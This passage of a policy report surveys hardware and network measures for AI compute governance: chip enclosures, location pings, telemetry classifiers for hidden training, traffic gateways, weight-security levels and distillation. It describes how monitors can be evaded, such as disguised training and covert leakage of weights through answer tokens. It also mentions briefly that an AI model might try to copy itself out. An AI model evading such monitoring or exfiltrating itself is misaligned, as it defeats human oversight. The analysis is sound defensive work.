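*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would provide more of this information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the AI chip and all its memory sit inside a protective enclosure with a second, smaller *guarantee processor*. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign records of the work and optionally block operations that break a rule. The owner could give a regulator a signed total without revealing the data or weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled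 Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both building the hardware into new chips and retrofitting existing ones.

If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might also destroy the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists several ways to destroy the chip, including a thin layer of reactive particles on its surface, acid, and a material that expands and shatters it. The enclosure would need its own power source to respond while unplugged, and a false alarm could destroy expensive hardware.

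A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends working on simpler measures in parallel. These include offline licences and "fixed sets", which allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips.

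### How close the hardware is to use

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, giving some of them different ratings for different versions.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, attestation based on existing commercial enclaves |
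| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Most of the core mechanisms for verifying a treaty are among the least developed. Ansari names six, and four of them are the examples in the "requires R&D" row. The other two are site inspections and controls on the chipmaking supply chain. Domestic regulators can rely on more mature tools, such as cloud records and identity checks on customers.

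These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and secret projects may be further ahead. But the conclusion about metering doesn't depend on fine judgements, since neither Petrie's blocks nor FlexHEG has been fabricated or tested against physical attacks.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such designs relatively easily because only a few companies make advanced chips. Ansari thinks this advantage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, even the fastest schedule would leave almost no margin.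 Older chips without the mechanism would also keep working.

### Preventing tampering or detecting it

A *tamper-proof* device would stop an attack, while a *tamper-evident* one would leave traces for an inspector to find. Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and to leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on a similar principle when it checks that states are not diverting nuclear material.

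A commercial company is the easiest adversary to defend against. It will mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks, and signed firmware can block many of these attempts. The risk of leaving evidence of tampering is also a strong deterrent for a company that faces fines and inspections.

Evidence is much less useful against a hidden private project that no inspector will ever visit. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly for this case. The main example is a secret $1 billion effort to unlock 10,000 or more chips, which could afford skilled attacks on individual chips, so the hardware has to resist them in practice.

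States have laboratories that can cut into a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari argues that these attacks don't scale, because editing thousands of chips one by one would cost too much. This is plausible for circuit editing but not for every physical attack. Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. Llama's 16,384 GPUs would fill 2,048 servers at eight per server, and at three minutes per server, one person could attack them all in a little over 100 hours. Enclosing the memory, as FlexHEG would, should make this attack much harder.

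KU Leuven also reports that an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. An ordinary server enclave is therefore not reliably tamper-evident either, so an inspector would need separate evidence that no one had tampered with the server, such as an unbroken seal on it or camera footage of the room.

A state could also plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, before any seal is in place. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of about 300 would very probably include at least one of them. If the backdoor were in every chip, any sample would contain it, but the inspectors would still have to recognise it among 80 billion transistors.

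### Who controls the switch

Buyers may object that an off-switch is itself a backdoor. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman argues that location tracking and remote disablement would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares this to European fears about the American F-35 fighter. The aircraft's users depend on the United States for maintenance, software and intelligence, which Washington could withhold, even though the aircraft has no secret kill switch. A country that imported licensed AI chips would depend even more directly on the licensing authority.

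The case for such controls is that ordinary enforcement is failing. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, and notes that the US agency responsible for export controls can't inspect every chip. Senator Tom Cotton and others introduced the Chip Security Act to require location verification in advanced chips, and this verification could use the same attestation keys. Kellerman warns that the resulting records could become a government database, and that even if they didn't, the authorities could subpoena them from exporters.

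Better engineering can answer some of these objections. FlexHEG's designers favour open-source guarantee processors so that buyers can examine the design, though they would still have to check that their chips match it. Governments could also share the signing key. If every government had to approve each licence, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, the majority could shut down the chips of a member it disagreed with.

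Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot remotely disable a nuclear facility. A chip that signed a record of its use but couldn't be disabled remotely would be closer to the IAEA model. Countries would no longer have to fear that someone abroad could switch off their chips, but a foreign inspector could still learn when a country was using its chips heavily.

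## Locating chips and recognising training runs

Most of the on-chip controls in the previous section are still designs. With chips already on sale, a regulator can attempt the simpler tasks of locating a chip and telling whether it is training a model.

### Measuring distance by delay

The most developed way to locate a chip uses a *ping*, a short message that asks for a reply. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended it for enforcing export controls. It works like this:

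1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 12 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 2,400 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,200 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. With several servers, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

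An owner can delay a chip's reply, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be. If a data centre in Malaysia adds 50 milliseconds, the radius grows by 5,000 km and the server can no longer rule out China. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is in a forbidden country, since an honest owner may have a poor connection. But the owner of a smuggled chip can't make its reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The sensible rule is to pass a chip only if it replies quickly enough to prove that it is near its approved site.

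The 1,200 km limit assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a verifier who thinks an owner might use a radio link should allow for 1,800 km. IAPS also warns about private fibre lines, which avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. A chip on such a line could appear closer than it is if the verifier has estimated distances from typical internet delays.

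Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, whereas IAPS expects delay measurements to be accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. However, IAPS notes that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and that the real signals may not reach inside a data centre. Export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, so low precision is tolerable except near borders. IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

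A chip can't respond to a ping if it is in a crate or a warehouse, or if its owner has disconnected it from the internet. A developer could train a model on disconnected chips and carry the result out on a disk. IAPS suggests investigating chips that stop reporting, but many of them will be in storage or broken. If 1% of a million exported chips failed to report in a given month, officials would have 10,000 to investigate.

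### Comparing pings with inspections

In 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of methods for locating AI chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network mapping and pings. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and all the other methods fell short on security. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise.

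The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is good evidence for the ranking, but a government can't use it to predict how many chips pings would catch, because nobody knows how many there are to find. One estimate is that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

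Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. He also thinks physical inspections would usefully supplement pings, especially for following up those leads.

### Identifying a chip without its key

A quick, correctly signed reply shows only that something near the server holds the chip's key. An owner who extracted the key could leave a decoy there to answer pings while the chip ran elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes instead identifying the chip by small physical differences that arise during manufacturing.

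Their test makes the many processing units on a GPU race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The units reach the counter in a slightly different order on each chip, and the results of many races form a fingerprint. The verifier's server sends a seed that determines when each unit joins a race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the server would send an unused seed and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint, so the owner couldn't reuse an old answer.

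Tee and Happel tested chip fingerprinting on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time. But picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of a million. They haven't tested whether a fingerprint stays the same when a chip ages, moves or changes temperature, and they can't yet rule out that an adversary could simulate a chip quickly enough to pass.

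Timing may be an even harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a 12-millisecond ping. If an owner made the test run 1% faster than the verifier expected, the chip would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. Registration would also take nearly 12 hours of running time on every chip before sale, if the verifier wanted to send each chip a new seed every day for five years and recorded eight runs per seed, as in the experiment.

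Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. A customer who rents the GPU can measure this without special permissions. The map hardly changed during six hours at full load. A program could tell two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of processing units, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. The study covered only five rented GPUs.

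Alpay and Alpay also tested location by using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at published locations, to time replies from the machine that held one of the GPUs. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one because its reading was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The result depended on having a device close by. The nearest one got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 km away from it. For a GPU in an area with fewer devices, the error could be as large as 270 km. In another test, which measured delays from the rented machine outwards, the tightest limit on distance was 3,168 km, and the method couldn't distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

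These measurements timed responses from an open network port on the host machine, not from the GPU itself. The certificate records the location and the fingerprint together, but this doesn't prove that both came from the same place. Alpay and Alpay describe their method as suited to cooperative hosts, since an uncooperative one can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

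US lawmakers want to make location checks compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the bill.

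In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, objected that the requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), a Spanish-language report, relays his account. NVIDIA never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

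The sponsors of the Chip Security Act have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version included the act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final text on 3 December. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill before the act could become law.

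The Act may require much less than pings. Infobae reports that companies could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements, and Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory software is one of the methods that failed CSET's security criterion. The Act also wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

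NVIDIA has begun to impose its own checks. On 30 November it announced that, for US government audits, *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must give more information about where their chips are, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. They will have to install Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that NVIDIA introduced in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that previously only companies seeking official partner status in Southeast Asia had to use it.

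TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that reads a server's measurements and sends them to NVIDIA. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement to use it starts or how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalties.

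Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is evidence against the claim that tracking is unworkable. It is much weaker evidence that tracking would stop smugglers, because a neocloud that intends to resell its chips can leave them out of the system. Only a visit or an inventory check against NVIDIA's sales records would then reveal that they were missing.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The US Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026. Enforcing these rules, or any limit on training, requires finding out what the chips are doing.

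### Telling training from other work

GPUs report measurements such as power use and temperature, which engineers call *telemetry*. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognise training from nine such readings, taken once a second. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. They don't include the model's weights or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip.

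Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because it also has to correct the weights. Training can still be disguised as inference, because the monitor can't see how many tokens the chip is processing, so high energy use could also mean a lot of inference. But the difference in energy use means that disguised training needs extra time or extra chips.

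Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 GPU-hours of telemetry from nine models of NVIDIA GPU running training, inference and other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a *random forest*, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether the chip is training a model. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether average power exceeded a certain level or whether power rose and fell regularly.

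They also tried to evade the classifier themselves. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. The early versions were easy to fool, and one missed some new disguises completely. To test the improved classifier, they hid each family from it during training.

| What the classifier had to recognise | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undisguised work of a kind it hadn't seen | 97.6% |
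| Disguises it hadn't seen, on average | 95.2% |
| Disguised training on several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| Disguises by an evader who had studied the previous classifier | 43 to 87% |

The 95.2% average excludes the disguises in the last row. A regulator would want to keep the classifier secret and update it often, since it recognised every disguise once it had been trained on examples. The result for several GPUs is encouraging because large models need many chips, and the data the chips exchange gives the classifier more information. However, the largest experiments used eight GPUs, and the same two researchers designed both the disguises and the defence. A company hiding a billion-dollar training run could put much more effort into disguising it.

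### Too many false alarms

Even a good classifier will produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, and 1% of them are training runs that a law covers. A test that is right 95% of the time will flag 95 of the 100 covered runs. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900 jobs, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged jobs will be covered runs.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does somewhat better. Over all their data, it recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 jobs, then shows the results if the provider first excludes jobs too small to matter.

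| Approach | Jobs tested | Covered runs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% test on every job | 10,000 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates on every job | 10,000 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 95% test on large jobs only | 200 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

The last row assumes that 200 large jobs remain, including all 100 covered runs. The provider can find large jobs from its billing records. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, and very few customers buy that much. A developer could obviously respond by splitting the run into smaller jobs under several accounts or at several providers, or by using the distributed training described earlier. Regulators would then have to work out which small jobs belong together, and each provider would have to classify its customers' work reliably.

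Size also matters because the classifier recognises training in general, while a law may cover only training above a threshold. If 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs were small, legal training runs, even a perfect classifier would flag all 1,000.

The published error rates also apply to half-minute stretches of telemetry, not to whole jobs. A day contains 2,880 half-minutes, so at a rate of 3.06% a day-long job with no training in it would set off about 88 false alarms. The provider could flag a job only if many of its half-minutes looked like training. This would greatly reduce false alarms if the errors were independent, but an unusual simulation that resembles training in one half-minute will probably resemble it in the next. A developer could also stay below the provider's limit by training for only part of the time, though the run would then take longer.

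A flag is therefore best used as a reason to ask the customer questions. The classifier outputs a probability, so its operator can choose how high that probability must be to raise a flag. An inspector looking for a secret training run would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to annoy its customers.

### When the owner controls the readings

A company can alter the readings from GPUs it owns, but a cloud customer usually can't alter the readings that the provider collects from rented ones. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

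Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the readings are genuine. For an owner-operated data centre, they call for a protected path from the counters to the monitoring program, signed reports that the owner can't replay, and a check that nobody has replaced the program. These depend on the hardware security covered in the previous section. Cloud providers could therefore use the classifier to monitor their customers now, but a regulator couldn't yet rely on it to monitor a provider or a state that owns its data centres.

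Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted readings by having an outside challenger send the GPU a calculation and measure how long the answer takes. If a task takes ten seconds on a free chip and the answer arrives after twenty, the chip was probably busy with something else. Some of their tasks use the circuits that AI models depend on most, while another checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory. The answers are easy to check, and a less powerful chip can't produce them in time.

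Such tests can suggest that a supposedly idle chip is working, but they don't identify the work. They also use power and take time away from legitimate jobs. Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators, not proof.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Another approach is to watch the building instead of the chips. A developer who secretly trains a model in a monitored data centre will usually want to get the weights out, or let people outside use the model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records everything entering and leaving:

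1. All the cluster's outside connections pass through the gateway, and inspectors make sure that there are no others.
2. The gateway removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites unused or arbitrary fields in each packet of data and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
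4. The verifier later picks some hashes and demands the matching data. The owner supplies it to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that the results match.

If the owner trained an undeclared model and sent out its weights, the record would contain data that no declared job could have produced. If the owner let outsiders use the model, its answers wouldn't match the declared model's.

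Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the gateway has cleaned the packets properly. Some packet fields must contain random numbers for security, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to hide a message, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result. For example, if the owner commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and gets 1101.

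Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they cite existing devices that do parts of the job fast enough. The biggest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences when re-running them, the owner can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running answers exactly, as Cankaya has done on some systems, would prevent most of this leakage. An owner could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but only at about a thousand bits a day.

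The gateway doesn't prevent secret computation inside the cluster. A state could use a hidden model there to answer a single military question, and the answer might be short enough to leak out slowly. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the connections between the chips to detect such work. They leave sealing the building to others, although a hidden radio transmitter or a signal on the power line would bypass the gateway. Inspectors can install a gateway only at a site they know about, and they may not know about a site if its chips were smuggled and have never answered a ping.

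## Protecting model weights from theft

Inspectors could use a gateway like the one just described to catch a data centre's owner sending out a secret model. The owner has to worry that a spy or a dishonest employee will send its weights to somebody else. Regulators should worry about this too, because a developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to a stolen copy.

Model weights are very valuable for their size. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights might take up a few terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. To use them, a thief also needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

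Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, since computing on encrypted numbers is still far too slow for a large model. A service that answers customers around the clock therefore always has decrypted weights in memory. The developer may not notice a theft, because it still has its own copy, and it can't cancel the stolen copy as it would a stolen password. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked.

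### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods range from hacking and password theft to bribery, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

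| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use weights without copying them | Two |
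| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose an attacker has four independent routes to the weights, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 19%, and if the developer closes one route completely, it falls only to 14%.

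RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It was especially doubtful about systems connected to the internet, since off-the-shelf products could not defend them against a determined and capable state.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels, but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed compromises, and a developer that implemented every item might still be vulnerable to the attackers named in the table.

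### What developers have reached

According to Chaver, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, RAND's report has become a voluntary industry standard, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it. Developers say much less about which security level they have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections, including two-person authorization for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It said these were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal that corresponds roughly to part of SL3.

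Outsiders have little evidence for checking such statements. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the leader of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was the speaker's impression rather than an audit result, and the speaker said it was "not publicly stated anywhere". An outside assessor could confirm that a developer meets parts of SL3 or SL4, since RAND includes compliance with existing US government standards in both. But RAND warns that judging whether a whole system meets a level is difficult and even controversial.

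In March 2026 the task force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare, such as shielded rooms and new chip features, because a company can't add them at short notice.

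The draft is written mainly for a developer whose models do most of its AI research. The models' value comes from use inside the company, so they can be useful on the SL5 network even though it has no outside connections. RAND had said that serving customers at SL5 would need more research, and the draft mostly avoids that problem by covering only development, training and internal use.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether any encrypted long-distance link is safe from state attackers. If none is, a developer that trains a model across several sites might have to carry updates between them on encrypted disks.

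The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has released a draft on the security of AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level. But Chaver estimates that only the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time people work on securing AI infrastructure against the gravest risks, and notes that customers currently demand far less than SL5.

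### Reducing access to the weights

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.5% chance of helping a thief, whether through bribery, blackmail or a stolen account. The table shows the chance that the thief has enough helpers to steal the weights, with and without a rule that two people must approve any copying.

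| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | 71% |
| 50 | 22% | 3% |

The two-person rule is much more useful when fewer people have access. With 500 people, a well-funded thief will probably find two who will help. The rule also works only if the second person examines the request, which a busy colleague may not do.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access to them, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. Much of this disagreement goes away if staff can use a model without being able to copy it. A researcher testing a new prompt, for example, needs only the model's answer. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore put the weights in isolated parts of the network that run only approved and signed programs, and keep most research outside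 those parts.

*Confidential computing* means running the model inside a trusted execution environment, so that an intruder who takes over the server's operating system still can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for production. Trusted execution environments are weak against someone who can physically attack the machine, but this is less of a problem for protecting weights than for checking a developer's claims, because here the developer wants the protection to work and can guard the building.

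Thiergart and colleagues point out two remaining gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the accompanying processor to isolate their memory, and current products don't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to get data out. They suggest allowing only programs that have been verified not to leak data, alone or together. They also expect some of these defences to help against an AI model that tries to copy itself out. The 2026 incidents with AI agents have made that possibility harder to dismiss.

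### Limiting outgoing data

If an intruder gets past all of this, the size of the weights can still slow the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. If hardware limits all traffic leaving the site to 10 megabits per second, sending out the weights takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^7 = 800,000 seconds

or about nine days. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 93 days. The limit works even if the intruder controls every computer inside, provided that the device enforcing it is separate and no other connection exists.

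A company that sells answers can't set the limit to zero, because it has to send the answers to customers. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits to send. A service that produces a million tokens per second therefore needs at least 17 megabits per second, enough to carry the weights out in five and a half days. The 200,000-GPU cluster in the previous section would need 6.8 gigabits per second, enough to carry them out in 20 minutes. Customers would notice if their answers stopped, but a thief who replaced only 1% of the cluster's traffic would still finish in about 33 hours.

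Compressing the weights shortens these times further. The four-bit model in the enclave experiment scored only about six points lower than the original, a loss many thieves would accept.

| Bits per weight | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 4 | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 2 | 2.3 days | 23 days |

The draft SL5 standard sets no specific limit on outgoing data and leaves developers to choose one based on the model's size and the likely attackers. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the site needs to send, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. Developers can reduce the output by, for example, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them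 ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They could both be right about different sites, since a closed research site can work with a far lower limit than a service with millions of users.

A network limit also only delays theft. Ninety-three days is enough if the developer detects the intruder in a week, but RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. And the limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

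### Copying a model through its public interface

A public interface can reveal some of a model's exact parameters, which many people had assumed were safe behind it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models by sending queries through the ordinary paid interface, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer isn't enough to run a model, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

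Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a bigger practical problem. It doesn't copy any weights, and developers routinely use it on their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

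By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of answers, the total would be about 1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is small for pretraining but a lot for teaching a model particular skills, such as coding. Of the misuse cases described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only one that involved the company's strongest classes of model was a case of distillation.

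The US government has endorsed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge the attributions, which rely on account records held only by the accused companies' American competitors.

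The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain this, though the advisory doesn't say so. There is fairly strong evidence of large-scale copying, but much weaker evidence of how much it contributed to any particular model.

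Ordinary access control, which decides who may use a system and what they may do there, is poorly suited to stopping distillation, because each account has permission to ask questions and each question may look harmless. One of Anthropic's example prompts asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A developer can recognize the campaign only from the pattern, when similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Banning accounts doesn't end the campaign, because resellers replace them and mix the traffic with that of unrelated customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies also buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, which a developer can hardly detect. Limits on outgoing data don't help either, because the stolen material is the answers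 the developer sells to customers.

The agencies recommend looking for unusual patterns of use, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altering answers could distort outside testing, because an evaluator who sends thousands of similar questions on one subject looks a lot like a distiller. If the developer's software flags her as one, she will be testing answers that other users don't get.

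### Where security and oversight conflict

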